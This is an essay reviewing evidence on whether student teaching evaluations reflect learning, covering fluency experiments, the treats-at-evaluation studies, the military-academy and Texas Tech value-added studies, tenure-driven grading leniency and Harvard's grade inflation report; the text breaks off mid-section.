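Psychologists call a lecture fluent when the instructor's delivery is smooth, confident and polished. In *Effects of Lecture Fluency and Instructor Experience on Students' Judgments of Learning* (2020), Carpenter, Northern and colleagues describe fluency as a powerful cue that can mislead students about how much they have learned.

To test this, researchers record the same instructor giving the same lecture twice, once smoothly and once haltingly. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture and asked students to predict their test scores before taking the test. Students who watched the fluent version rated the instructor higher but did not consistently do better on the test. In a later experiment, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not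 better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that fluent teaching made students more confident that they had learned the material but did not improve their learning.

This is better evidence of bias than the Dr. Fox film, because the lectures made sense and students had something to learn from them. It also fits the Ohio State evidence that students judge their own learning poorly. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* reports the same link between fluency and ratings in an actual course. But a fluent instructor in an actual course may also be better prepared, so the correlation alone doesn't show bias.

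The fluency experiments seem to conflict with Ware and Williams, who found that expressive delivery raised test scores. The results may differ because humor and warmth hold students' attention and smooth delivery alone does not. Students may also have stopped listening to the Dr. Fox lectures that were delivered flatly.

### Learning more while feeling that one has learned less

In the fluency experiments, students learned about equally well from two lectures but overrated one of them. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues found that the feeling of learning can even move in the opposite direction from actual learning.

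meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*, a summary for teachers, describes a study that compared two ways of teaching large introductory physics courses. In the passive classes, experienced instructors with high student ratings gave lectures. In the active classes, students worked in groups and then got feedback from the instructor. Each student took a class of each kind. The researchers assigned students at random, everyone got the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade students that either method was better. The students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less.

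Some of them explained why in interviews. They found the active classes "disjointed", disliked the frequent switches between group work and feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

More generally, effort can feel like a failure to learn because people judge how well they know something partly by how easily they take it in. This is usually sensible, since familiar things do feel easy, but ease can have other causes. For example, people who study words in larger type expect to remember them better, but they don't.

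A polished lecture can mislead students in much the same way. When an expert solves a physics problem at the board, every step looks obvious. Students can easily mistake following the solution for being able to produce it, and they don't find out which steps they would have missed. Students who try the problem themselves get stuck and discover what they don't understand, which is unpleasant but gives them a chance to fix the gap. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning.

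However, difficulty alone doesn't help students learn. The halting lectures in the fluency experiments were presumably harder to follow, but students didn't learn more from them. To learn more, students have to put the effort into the physics rather than into following a poor speaker.

One of the researchers suggested in the Harvard Gazette article *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019) that this feeling of learning might lead students to rate a brilliant lecturer very highly. That is plausible, since some forms ask students how much they learned. But students' ratings at the end of a term may differ from their feelings about individual classes, because by then they have had more time to get used to the method and have seen some exam results. A Boise State University summary of the paper notes that these students had little experience of student-centered college classes,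 so the discomfort may partly wear off.

### Chocolate and cookies

According to The Harvard Crimson's *Chocolate is a legendary aphrodisiac* (2007), Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee had noticed that teachers fairly often handed out treats around evaluation time. They ran an experiment in three classes at the University of Illinois at Chicago to see whether treats raised ratings. Each class had one professor and two sections under the same teaching assistant, as The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007) explains. In three of the six sections, the stranger who handed out the evaluation forms also offered students some "leftover" chocolate. Those students rated their teachers considerably higher than the others did, according to The Sundial's *Many people love chocolate*.

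This is a useful test because the chocolate came after the teaching that students were rating, so it could not have improved that teaching. Students also had no reason to thank the teacher, because the chocolate came from a stranger. They were presumably just in a better mood. Jee thought that something unpleasant just before the evaluation, such as a bad exam grade, would probably also affect the ratings. The main weakness is that six sections are very few, and one section can be friendlier than another for other reasons.

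A German trial, *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, seems to be the closest thing to a replication of the chocolate study. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues found that ratings also rose when students had cookies during the session itself. This is slightly weaker evidence of bias, because cookies might make a session more pleasant or keep hungry students alert. Still, neither treat has much to do with good teaching, and since most courses collect ratings only once, a treat needs to influence students only on that day.

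### When charm helps students learn

To tell whether charm helps students learn or only raises ratings, a study has to change the delivery, keep the content the same, and measure both ratings and learning. Ware and Williams did this, and so did the fluency experiments. The 1973 study and Peer and Babad's replication could not measure learning because the lecture had nothing in it to learn. Even the better experiments mostly tested students soon after a lecture or two, so they provide little evidence about how students would do in later courses.

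Enthusiasm seems to help somewhat. Strømsø cites Kenneth Feldman's review of 32 studies, in which students' ratings of a teacher's enthusiasm had an average correlation of 0.27 with their achievement. Part of this correlation could arise because students who are doing well find their teachers more inspiring. In an experiment by Towler and Dipboye, students who heard an expressive and well-organized lecturer did better than others at memorizing material but not at solving problems.

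The effect of charm seems to depend largely on what it draws attention to. Harp and Maslich gave students a lecture on how lightning forms. One version added interesting but unimportant details, such as the danger lightning poses to swimmers and golfers. Students who heard those details did worse on tests of both memory and understanding. In a related study of written texts, readers recognized that such details were less important than the main points, but still remembered the main points less well because of them.

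A teacher who gets excited about how lightning forms will probably help students learn, while one who keeps telling them about golfers struck by lightning may hinder their learning. Students could easily give both teachers top marks for use of examples.

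## Do students learn more from highly rated teachers?

Students of highly rated teachers often do slightly better on the course's final exam, but the advantage may not last. In studies that follow students into later courses, the link between a teacher's rating and the students' later results ranges from negative to weakly positive. One large study also followed students into work and found no link between their teachers' ratings and their earnings.

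The experiments with recorded lectures were too short to settle this, and real courses are harder to study. Teachers usually write and grade their own exams, so high grades may only mean the exam was easy. Students also tend to choose their teachers, and a popular teacher may attract better students.

### Many sections, one exam

The multi-section design avoids the problem of easy exams. A large introductory course has many sections, each with its own teacher, but all students follow the same syllabus and take the same final exam. A researcher then checks whether the sections with the highest-rated teachers also have the best exam results.

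In 1981 Peter Cohen combined data on 68 courses of this kind from 41 studies. The overall rating of the instructor had a moderate average correlation of 0.43 with exam results. For decades this was the main evidence that students learn more from teachers they rate highly.

Cohen also found that the correlation was higher when students knew their final grades before they rated the teacher, so part of it may reflect their satisfaction with their grades rather than how much they learned.

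Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalyzed Cohen's review and later ones, and found a more basic problem. Small studies reported moderate or large correlations, while large studies reported little or none. The sample size in a multi-section study is the number of sections, so a course with 2,000 students in ten sections provides only ten pairs of numbers. A correlation based on ten pairs has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test, while 0.2 is enough with 100 sections. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those that found a large correlation by luck, which would produce the pattern Uttl and colleagues found.

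Sections can also differ in their students' prior ability. Able students do well on the exam whoever teaches them, and they may be happier with the teacher as a result. Once Uttl and colleagues accounted for small studies and prior ability, the correlation vanished. They concluded that ratings explain at most 1 percent of the variation in learning, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

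Corrections for small studies involve some guesswork, because small studies may also differ from large ones in other ways, such as how carefully researchers ran them. There may still be a weak positive link between ratings and learning, but a correlation of 0.43 is almost certainly much too high.

### Random assignment at the Air Force Academy

Even when all students take the same exam, researchers can't tell from the scores whether a teacher explained calculus well or drilled students on the exam questions. To find out, they need to know how the same students do later, and those students must not have chosen their teachers.

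In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there take about 30 compulsory courses, and the registrar assigns them to sections at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. In introductory calculus, all sections share a syllabus and an exam. The teachers divide the grading by question, so one marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. They set no quizzes or assignments of their own, so a lenient teacher has almost no way to raise grades.

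After calculus, all students, even future humanities majors, have to take courses that build on it, including more calculus, statistics, physics and several kinds of engineering. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how each calculus teacher affected students' results in calculus and, separately, in the later courses.

A teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus results raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations. Teachers' effects on results in later courses varied by the same amount. But most teachers who did well on one measure did not do well on the other.

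Students gave higher ratings to teachers who raised their current results. One item on the form asked how effectively the instructor had helped the student learn. Teachers who averaged one point higher on this item were 0.54 standard deviations higher in their effect on calculus results, but 0.45 lower in their effect on results in later courses. All six items that Carrell and West reported showed the same pattern, including the one about how much the student had learned. The teacher with the worst effect on later courses had the sixth-highest ratings.

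The pattern for experience was the opposite of the pattern for ratings. Students whose teachers had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than students of less experienced teachers, but better in later courses.

Carrell and West could only speculate about the reasons, and they suggested three:

- All the teachers saw the exam in advance. Less experienced ones may have stuck closely to what was on it, while experienced ones covered more and gave students a deeper understanding.
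- Students who found calculus easy may have picked up poor study habits, or an inflated idea of their own ability.
- Students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for the low grade. In that case the "better" teachers were just the ones whose students got a fright.

The harm to any one student is very small. Teachers rated one point higher had effects on later courses that were 0.45 standard deviations worse, but a difference of one standard deviation between teachers changes student performance by only 0.05 standard deviations. A one-point higher rating therefore corresponds to a drop in student performance of about 0.02 standard deviations, which no student would notice. The finding is important mainly because the relationship is negative, and a college that promotes by ratings wants at least to avoid promoting the wrong people.

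There is also some reason to doubt that the link between ratings and later results is negative. In Carrell and West's main model, teachers' effects on calculus and on later courses have a correlation of only about −0.15, and the true value could easily be zero or positive. When they estimated the two effects for each teacher and ranked the teachers, the correlation was −0.68. The comparison with ratings uses those individual estimates. If the method exaggerates the trade-off between current and later results, it probably exaggerates the negative link with ratings too.

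The more obvious objection is that the academy is unusual. All its students have jobs waiting for them in the Air Force, and only about 40 percent of its classroom instructors have the highest degree in their field.

### Bocconi and the Naval Academy

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar result at a civilian university, Bocconi in Milan. They studied about 1,200 students who entered in 1998 and were randomly assigned to classes in compulsory courses with common exams. They measured each teacher's effectiveness by how that teacher's students did in later courses. The economist Morrill (2026) notes in *Degrading the Grade* that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings, and more effective teachers got worse ones.

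Braga and colleagues argue that students rate how pleasant the course was for them. A good teacher makes students work hard during the term, but most of the benefit comes after they have handed in the evaluation form. To support this explanation, Braga and colleagues showed that ratings also varied with the weather on the day of the evaluation. They found that ratings matched effectiveness better in classes with many high-ability students, who may find hard work less painful. The main limitation is that the study covers one entering class at one university.

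Neither study could reveal much about teachers who grade generously, because common exams left teachers little control over grades. Teachers at the US Naval Academy have more control. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues used the academy's records from 1997 to 2017 in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (2021). First-semester students there can't choose their courses or teachers, and can't switch later. In some courses, a committee writes and grades the final exam, but the individual teacher decides the overall course grade. Insler and colleagues could therefore measure how much a teacher improved exam results separately from how generously the teacher graded.

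Teachers who raised results on the common exam also raised results in the follow-on course. This contradicts the pattern at the Air Force Academy and suggests that good exam results need not come from shallow teaching. But teachers who graded generously hurt their students' later performance. Insler and colleagues think easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much they need to study.

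Insler and colleagues took their ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students score teachers on overall quality and difficulty. Students of teachers with higher overall ratings did worse later. But teachers whom students considered easy also tended to have high overall ratings. Among teachers of equal difficulty, students did better later if their teacher had a higher overall rating. Difficulty still had a much larger effect than the overall rating.

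Students at the Naval Academy recognized something about good teaching, but their preference for easy courses outweighed this in their ratings. The most worrying teachers were both easy and well liked. Someone reading ordinary evaluations can identify an easy teacher whom students dislike, but would probably mistake an easy, popular one for an excellent teacher.

The ratings are the weak part of this study. Posting on RateMyProfessors is voluntary, and students with strong opinions are presumably more likely to do it. Insler and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of over 0.6 between the site's ratings and official ones, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

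### Studies that favor the ratings

The best-known positive result comes from the University of Toronto. In *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement*, Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009) concluded that student evaluations measure an instructor's influence on students well, while rank and salary do not. They studied first-year courses, where students know little about the instructors. They also compared each student's results across courses, and compared different instructors of the same course, which removes many differences in student ability and subject.

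Hoffmann and Oreopoulos found that replacing one instructor with another rated one standard deviation higher raised average grades by 0.5 percentage points. It also made students 1.3 percentage points less likely to drop the class and increased the number of courses they later took in the same subject by about 4 percent.

These effects are small, and lenient grading could produce all of them. An easy instructor gives higher grades, loses fewer students and leaves more of them thinking they are good at the subject. Still, the rise in the number of later courses students take could be a real benefit, because a lecturer who persuades someone to study more economics has achieved something even if exam results don't improve. The academy studies can't detect this benefit because their students have to take the follow-on courses anyway.

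Evidence from schools also provides some support. J-PAL's *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States* describes research in six school districts that measured teachers by their pupils' past results, classroom observations and student surveys. These measures accurately identified the teachers whose pupils went on to get higher test scores. This is encouraging, but pupils usually spend far more time with a teacher than college students do, and the teachers could not grade the tests leniently.

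De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2019) studied algebra instructors at the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university, in *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education*. Effective instructors raised students' results in their own courses and in later ones, according to Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* (2017). This agrees with the findings from the Naval Academy rather than those from the Air Force Academy. But Education Next's *Measuring Up* reports that student evaluations had no significant correlation with an instructor's effect on results in later courses.

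### Comparing students with similar course histories

Random assignment of students to teachers is rare outside places like military academies. *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) describes a method for estimating a teacher's value-added, which is how much the teacher changes students' later results compared with other teachers of similar students. Any university with student transcripts could use the method.

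Deciding which students are similar is difficult. Suppose two students with the same grades take organic chemistry, one to get into medical school and the other to become a chemist. They may well choose different teachers, and they will probably earn different salaries regardless of how they are taught. A researcher can't distinguish them by their past grades but can by their other courses. The future doctor has probably taken psychology and sociology to prepare for the medical school entrance exam, and the future chemist has taken engineering mathematics.

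Warnick and colleagues therefore sorted the students in each course into groups with similar course histories, and compared students in the same group who had different teachers. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{result}_i = \text{background}_i + \text{classmates}_i + \text{history group}_i + \text{course and term} + \text{value-added}_j + \text{noise}_i$$

where *i* is the student and *j* the teacher. Background includes earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The result is either the student's average grade in the next semester or the student's earnings six years after starting college.

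They checked the method at Purdue University in Indiana. Since fall 2018, Purdue has often assigned students by an algorithm that takes their ranked preferences and breaks ties at random. The course-history method's rankings of teachers had a correlation of 0.83 with rankings based on this random assignment.

They also estimated value-added from the years before the policy, and tested how well it predicted students' results after more of the assignments became random. If the estimates were right, a predicted gain of 0.1 grade points should have produced an average gain of 0.1. The actual gain was about 72 percent of the prediction. With the controls that researchers normally use for schoolteachers, which leave out course histories, it was only 33 percent. The new method is clearly better, but some bias seems to remain.

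Warnick and colleagues then applied it to 33 public universities in Texas. For Texas Tech, one of the 33, they also collected student evaluations from 2006 to 2023, covering more than 3,000 instructors. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, associated with a teaching score one standard deviation higher.

| Items on the form | Value-added to later grades | Value-added to earnings | Grading leniency |
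|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor overall | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Effectiveness of teaching | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Course overall | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

Teaching scores predict later grades only slightly. Even the best items account for only about 1 percent of the differences between instructors in how much they raise students' later grades. Uttl and colleagues used a completely different method and arrived at about the same figure as an upper limit. The link between teaching scores and students' earnings is indistinguishable from zero.

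Warnick and colleagues say in their summary that ratings correlate about twice as strongly with leniency as with value-added to grades. Morrill, citing an April 2026 version of their paper, puts the ratio at about three, so the gap is apparently wider in that version.

I would not read too much into the exact ratio, whichever version is right.

 

An average grade is easy to measure accurately, but value-added is noisy, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The leniency measure also doesn't adjust for students' backgrounds, so a teacher with unusually good students would look lenient.

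The earnings estimates need even more caution. Warnick and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises students' later earnings by 17 percent, which is a lot for a single course. If teachers' effects simply added up over the roughly 40 courses in a degree, luck with teachers alone would make graduates' earnings vary more than they do, even in fields with unequal pay such as engineering. So the effects must overlap heavily, or the estimates include something besides teaching, such as ambitious students choosing the same instructors. If the estimates do include something else, their lack of a link with ratings is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems.

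### Why the results differ

| Study | Setting | Outcome | Link with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Multi-section courses | Common exam | Moderately positive |
| Uttl and colleagues | Multi-section courses | Common exam | About zero |
| Carrell and West | Air Force Academy | Common exam | Positive |
| Carrell and West | Air Force Academy | Later courses | Negative |
| Braga and colleagues | Bocconi | Later courses | Negative |
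| Insler and colleagues | Naval Academy | Follow-on course | Negative, but positive at equal difficulty |
| Hoffmann and Oreopoulos | Toronto | Grades, dropping out of the class, further courses | Positive but small |
| De Vlieger and colleagues | Phoenix | Later courses | Not significant |
| Warnick and colleagues | Texas Tech | Next semester's grades | Weakly positive |
| Warnick and colleagues | Texas Tech | Earnings | About zero |

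Much of the disagreement comes from which results studies compare ratings with. Ratings look most accurate when compared with results in the same course, where students can see how they are doing when they fill in the form. They look less accurate when compared with later results, which students can't yet know.

The Naval Academy study suggests another reason. Students seem to give higher ratings both for good teaching, which helps them later, and for easy courses, which don't. Highly rated teachers will therefore look good where teachers differ mostly in skill, but harmful where they differ mostly in how easy their courses are. Leniency can't explain the Air Force result, because calculus teachers there had little control over grades, but coaching students for the exam could have had a similar effect.

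Later grades are also a better measure of earlier teaching when students can't avoid courses that build on it. At the academies, a student with a weak foundation in calculus still has to take engineering, where the weakness shows in their grades. At Texas Tech, the same student could switch to a subject with less mathematics and do well, so their average the next semester wouldn't reflect the weakness.

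For an ordinary university, the Texas Tech estimate is probably the best guide, because it covers thousands of instructors in many subjects. It implies that choosing a highly rated teacher will, on average, raise a student's later grades very slightly. The academy and Bocconi results are less likely to be distorted by students choosing their own teachers, but they come from unusual courses and fewer teachers.

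### Who keeps teaching

Warnick and colleagues also checked whether Texas Tech's instructors without long-term contracts were still teaching there the following year. Instructors with evaluation scores one standard deviation higher were 4 percentage points more likely to return. Those with scores in the bottom 5 percent were much less likely to return than the group just above them, although more than half did. Neither measure of value-added predicted who stayed.

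The sharp drop at the very bottom suggests that the university dismissed some instructors over their scores, but it doesn't prove this. Some instructors with terrible evaluations must have left because they were miserable.

Warnick and colleagues simulated a policy in which the university replaced about as many instructors as it does now, but chose which ones to replace by their value-added to earnings. They estimated that students' average earnings would rise by 2.7 percent. No university could adopt this policy as it stands, because the earnings data arrive up to six years after the course. The estimate also depends on the suspiciously large effects of teachers on earnings. The university could instead use students' grades from the next semester, which are available much sooner, but earnings would rise less.

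The Texas Tech figures also suggest, as a rough estimate, that keeping the instructors with the best scores would alone take a very long time to change how a department grades. An instructor who is one standard deviation more lenient than average scores about 0.16 standard deviations higher, and that difference is associated with a chance of staying about 0.6 percentage points higher each year. Selection could work faster near the bottom of the scores, where a small difference in rating makes a larger difference to an instructor's chance of staying.

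## Do teachers lower their standards to win better scores?

Some almost certainly do, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Teachers widely believe that strict grading and heavy workloads lower their teaching scores. In the best natural experiment on the question, professors graded more leniently when they faced a tenure review that counted student evaluations. It is much less clear how much evaluations contributed to the long rise in college grades, because several other things pushed grades up over the same period.

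### What teachers say about their own grading

In *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, Stroebe (2016) cites several studies of faculty opinion, including Ryan, Anderson and Birchler (1980) and Birnbaum (2000). Many teachers think the average student prefers courses with little work and high grades. Stroebe concludes that most teachers know grades influence their ratings, and that some grade leniently to improve them.

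It is hard to know how many teachers act on this belief, because surveys may count too few or too many. Few people like to admit that they lowered their standards to be popular, so a survey may miss many of those who did. But teachers who resent evaluations are probably more likely to answer a survey about them, and they have a reason to say that evaluations ruin teaching. They can distort the results more when fewer teachers reply, which is a risk with the AAUP's 2014 survey because so few answered it.

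Commercial polls deserve even less weight. According to The College Fix's *‘Grade grubbing’ explodes as students beg for better grades, educators give in*, the website Intelligent.com surveyed nearly 300 educators, and 82 percent said they had given in to students' requests for higher grades. The sample mixed high school teachers with professors. Teachers also might have given in because the student was right or to end the argument, rather than to win better ratings.

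Surveys also miss cases where teachers lower their standards without deciding to. Stroebe, following Greenwald and Gillmore, points out that a teacher with poor ratings may change something about the course and keep the change if ratings improve. Suppose students complain that a difficult topic went by too fast, and the teacher spends an extra week on it. Grades and ratings both go up, so the teacher keeps the extra week. A few other topics no longer fit into the term, and the course has become easier, although the teacher only meant to explain the difficult topic properly.

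That teacher could honestly say in a survey that they had never lowered their standards to get better ratings. Standards can therefore drift toward what students like even if no teacher knows what that is.

### What teachers do when their jobs are at stake

Comparing teachers who need good ratings with teachers who don't is more informative. Keng (2018) made this comparison in *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency*, using a public university in Taiwan where a tenure policy applied to some assistant professors but not others. The university used student evaluations as a measure of teaching in its tenure decisions.

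Keng compared the two groups and found four differences:

- Professors under the tenure policy graded more leniently, and their students were 15 percent less likely to fail. If 10 in 100 students would otherwise have failed a class, 8 or 9 would fail under the policy.
- Their students did worse in later courses, by 0.32 standard deviations of the average grade.
- Their students studied 3 percent less.
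- Their students missed 10 percent fewer classes.

This is good evidence that pressure over tenure makes professors grade more easily, but weaker evidence that evaluations are the reason, because tenure decisions usually depend on research too. An assistant professor who is rushing to publish has less time to prepare classes, and lenient grading saves time because students rarely dispute a good grade. That could account for much of the drop in later grades. But the fall in absences is a little surprising if these professors were simply neglecting their teaching. Perhaps they made their classes more pleasant, which would fit an attempt to please students.

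Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero found that women on temporary or tenure-track contracts gave students significantly higher grades than women with tenure did, according to Wake Forest University's *New study looks at gender, teaching contracts and grade inflation*. Women who gave higher grades on average were also more likely to keep their jobs.

A similar pattern appears at a university that converts some of its part-time temporary posts into permanent full-time ones. Temporary lecturers there gave higher grades than permanent ones, though students learned about as much from both and rated them about equally effective. Lenient grading may have had no effect on the temporary lecturers' ratings, or it may have kept them from being lower.

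These comparisons are imperfect because temporary and tenured teachers may differ in age, experience and the courses they teach. But one likely bias would make them understate the effect of job security. If universities tend to keep lenient graders, as Griffith and Sovero's results suggest for women, then the teachers who reach tenure should be more lenient than average to begin with. Tenured women still gave lower grades than untenured women.

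### Harvard's report on its own grades

In October 2025, Harvard College's dean of undergraduate education published *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), an account of why the college's teachers grade as they do. According to the account, As made up 24 percent of all grades in 2005, 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025. Harvard's guidelines define an A as work of "exceptional quality".

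Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty that summer. About half said they could not give students the grades they had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One teacher thought it took considerable "strength of character", and another thought it was possible only after tenure.

These answers don't represent the whole faculty. The office concentrated on people who could speak for others, such as directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses, and Claybaugh gives no response rate. Evaluations were also only one of the teachers' reasons for grading high. Some did not want to be stricter than their colleagues, and others feared complaints from students or doubted that the administration would support them.

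Still, Claybaugh thinks the pressure grew after a change in the evaluations. Until 2008, students on a college committee handed out the forms and published the results, and teachers could opt out. The faculty then voted to make participation compulsory and put the university's research office in charge. Students use the results, now called Q scores, to choose courses. Vatan and Xue (2020) say a course's overall rating and weekly workload are probably the most noticeable figures.

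Almost everyone who teaches at Harvard has some reason to care about these scores. Graduate students and lecturers outside the tenure track fear that low scores will limit their job prospects, tenure-track professors worry about tenure, and tenured professors want to attract students to their subjects. The Harvard Crimson once reported that graduate students with very low scores got a letter from the dean and extra training. The fear of losing a job also has some basis outside Harvard, since Texas Tech kept instructors with high scores more often than those with lower scores.

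Nina Zipser and Lisa Mincielli analyzed the scores for Harvard in March 2025. They found that grades predicted an instructor's Q score only slightly and workload did not predict it at all. Claybaugh notes that teachers nevertheless believed both determined their scores.

Research may well have led teachers to believe that hard courses get low scores. According to The Harvard Crimson, a 2006 memo to a Harvard task force on teaching cited studies that identified over a dozen possible sources of bias in student evaluations, including grading policy and workload.

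A mistaken belief about what raters want can change behavior as much as a correct one. If a lecturer thinks an extra problem set will lower their score, they may drop it even if students would not have minded. The mistake is hard to correct, because a lecturer who drops the problem set doesn't find out that the score would have stayed the same. A lecturer who keeps it and gets a bad score for some other reason will probably blame the problem set.

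### Is the belief mistaken?

Harvard's teachers may be less mistaken about grades than the analysis suggests. When most grades are As, average grades vary little between classes, so they can't predict evaluation scores well. A teacher who graded much more harshly than the others could still get lower scores.

Harvard teachers want to know what would happen to someone who started giving a lot of Bs. One student told Claybaugh's office that students are "terrified of the A-", and when Wellesley required lower grades, teachers' ratings fell. Something similar may have happened at Harvard after Claybaugh's report. The share of As fell to 53.4 percent in fall 2025, and some teachers said their Q scores had gone down, according to Fox News. Claybaugh told instructors not to worry about the effect on their evaluations. The teachers' anecdotes are weak evidence, since some teachers' scores fall every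 term. A cap on As should provide better evidence. Harvard's faculty has since voted to introduce one from fall 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Harvard University has an A-grade problem*.

The belief about workload looks more clearly wrong, because workload presumably varies between courses much more than grades do. But the analysis doesn't quite settle that question either. Students may spend long hours on a course because the teacher demands it or because they love the subject. If they dislike compulsory work but do extra work for teachers they admire, the two effects could cancel out, and workload would appear not to matter even though a teacher who doubled the reading could lose points.

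So teachers are probably right that giving lower grades would lower their scores, though they may exaggerate how much. They have less reason to fear that assigning more work would do the same.

### Do evaluations explain grade inflation?

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in achievement. Stroebe argues that student evaluations are a major cause of it in the United States, because universities began to base promotions and pay on them, which gave teachers a strong incentive to please students.

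The timing partly supports the idea that teachers lower their standards to win better scores. The share of American colleges that collected evaluations rose from 29 percent in 1973 to 68 percent in 1983 and 86 percent in 1993. After leveling off, grades began to rise again in the 1980s, by about 0.10 to 0.15 grade points per decade. The average grade rose from 2.93 in 1991–92 to 3.11 in 2006–07.

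But the timing of grade increases doesn't fit Stroebe's argument well. Grades also rose in the 1930s and 1940s, and they rose steeply in the 1960s, when most colleges presumably did not yet collect evaluations. They then leveled off in the 1970s, just as evaluations were spreading quickly. At Harvard, evaluations became compulsory in 2008, but the share of As kept rising slowly in the early 2010s, as it had before, and rose faster later in the decade. Teachers may have taken several years to start worrying about the new scores, though such a long delay makes the connection harder to establish.

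High school grades also make it harder to attribute the rise in college grades to evaluations. Average high school grades have risen by 0.48 points since the mid-1980s, compared with 0.35 points for college grades, according to Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*. University evaluations can't have caused the rise in high schools, so something else must be able to raise grades by at least as much as they have risen in colleges. Students used to high grades may also expect them in college. Harvard's class of 2029 had a median high school average of 3.89.

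There are several other candidates:

- **Competition for students.** At Harvard, a course with many students guarantees teaching work for graduate students and can help a department gain new posts. A department that grades strictly may lose students to one that doesn't, and one teacher described the result as "a race to the bottom". Manhattan Institute's *A for Average* traces similar pressure to the 1970s, when universities feared that enrollment would fall.
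- **Pressure from students.** Walker, in *Nearly 7 in 10 Professors Report Being Bullied*, describes a survey of 189 university employees in the US, Canada and the UK. Thirty percent said students had pressured them for a better grade, by means such as threatened appeals, malicious complaints and negative online reviews.
- **Sympathy and the pandemic.** Harvard encouraged teachers to remember that many students were struggling, and many responded by grading more leniently, particularly during the year of remote classes. At Swarthmore, a small college in Pennsylvania, the average grade peaked at 3.68 in 2020, according to The Phoenix's *College Data Reveals Rise in Average Grades Over Past Two Decades* (2026). It had been 3.42 in 2005 and was still 3.62 in 2024.
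- **The Vietnam War.** One theory about the 1960s is that professors raised grades to keep students from failing out of college and being drafted.
- **New kinds of assignments.** Many Harvard teachers replaced major exams with frequent small assignments, or with group and creative projects. Some found that small assignments rewarded effort more than mastery, and that the projects were hard to grade finely.

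Better students seem unlikely to explain the rise in grades across the country as a whole. Stroebe notes that average scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, fell by 5 percent between 1969 and 1993. In Los Angeles high schools, Denning and colleagues found that grades rose even among students with similar test scores. Between 2004 and 2013, the average grade of students with roughly average scores rose by 0.23 points. Stroebe's national figures can't rule out that individual colleges, such as Harvard or Swarthmore, admit stronger students than they used to.

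These causes are hard to separate from evaluations. A student can pressure a professor by threatening a bad review only because reviews matter. Published scores also help students choose courses, so a department that wants more students has another reason to care about its scores.

Evaluations may also do more to keep grades high than to raise them. A teacher gains little by raising grades when everyone else does too, but once the average has gone up, the first teacher to return to the old standard looks harsh. A temporary cause, such as a war or a pandemic, could therefore leave grades permanently higher. Swarthmore's figures only partly fit this explanation. Nearly every department in the humanities and social sciences gave higher average grades in 2025 than in 2019, but some natural science departments had returned to their earlier levels.

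Evaluations have probably added to grade inflation, but the evidence doesn't show that they are its main cause, and nobody seems to have measured how much they contributed.

### Do students study less?

Philip Babcock and Mindy Marks estimated that full-time American college students spent 40 hours a week on classes and studying in 1961 and 27 in 2003. Stroebe attributes part of this decline to evaluations too. Students have less reason to study if teachers assign less work to please them and they can get an A without much effort.

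The explanation is plausible, but evaluations probably account for only a small part of the fall from 40 hours to 27, which is a drop of about a third. Keng found that students of professors under the tenure policy studied just 3 percent less, which is less than half an hour a week for someone who studies 15 hours.

At Harvard, the time students reported spending on each course outside class actually rose, from 5.55 hours a week in spring 2015 to 6.30 in spring 2025, while A grades became much more common. Claybaugh nonetheless found that grades limited students' effort in any one course. Students did what they needed to get an A and then turned to other things, such as extra courses or demanding activities outside class.

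Some students in reading-heavy courses did less work than average, and teachers in those subjects had cut readings or replaced novels with short stories. Claybaugh thinks this is partly because students arrive with less practice at reading difficult texts. A professor who cuts a novel may therefore be responding to what students can manage rather than trying to avoid a bad score.

### Does lenient grading harm students later?

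The best evidence that generous grading harms college students still comes from the US Naval Academy, where Insler and colleagues found that it did more harm outside science and engineering.

Two recent studies follow students for longer, but both are about high school teachers. Neither includes students' ratings of their teachers, so neither can show whether the teachers were lenient to win approval. However, in a survey described in *Where Teachers Say the Pressure to Change Grades Comes From* (Will, 2024), about four in ten teachers said parents and students had pressed them to change grades in the past year, and more than a quarter said their principals had. The two studies do provide evidence about the effects of leniency, whatever its cause.

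Denning and colleagues used records from Los Angeles and from Maryland, where they could also follow students into college and work. They estimated how much higher each teacher's grades were than students' test scores and past records would predict. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{grade}_i = \text{test score}_i + \text{past record}_i + \text{leniency}_j + \text{noise}_i$$

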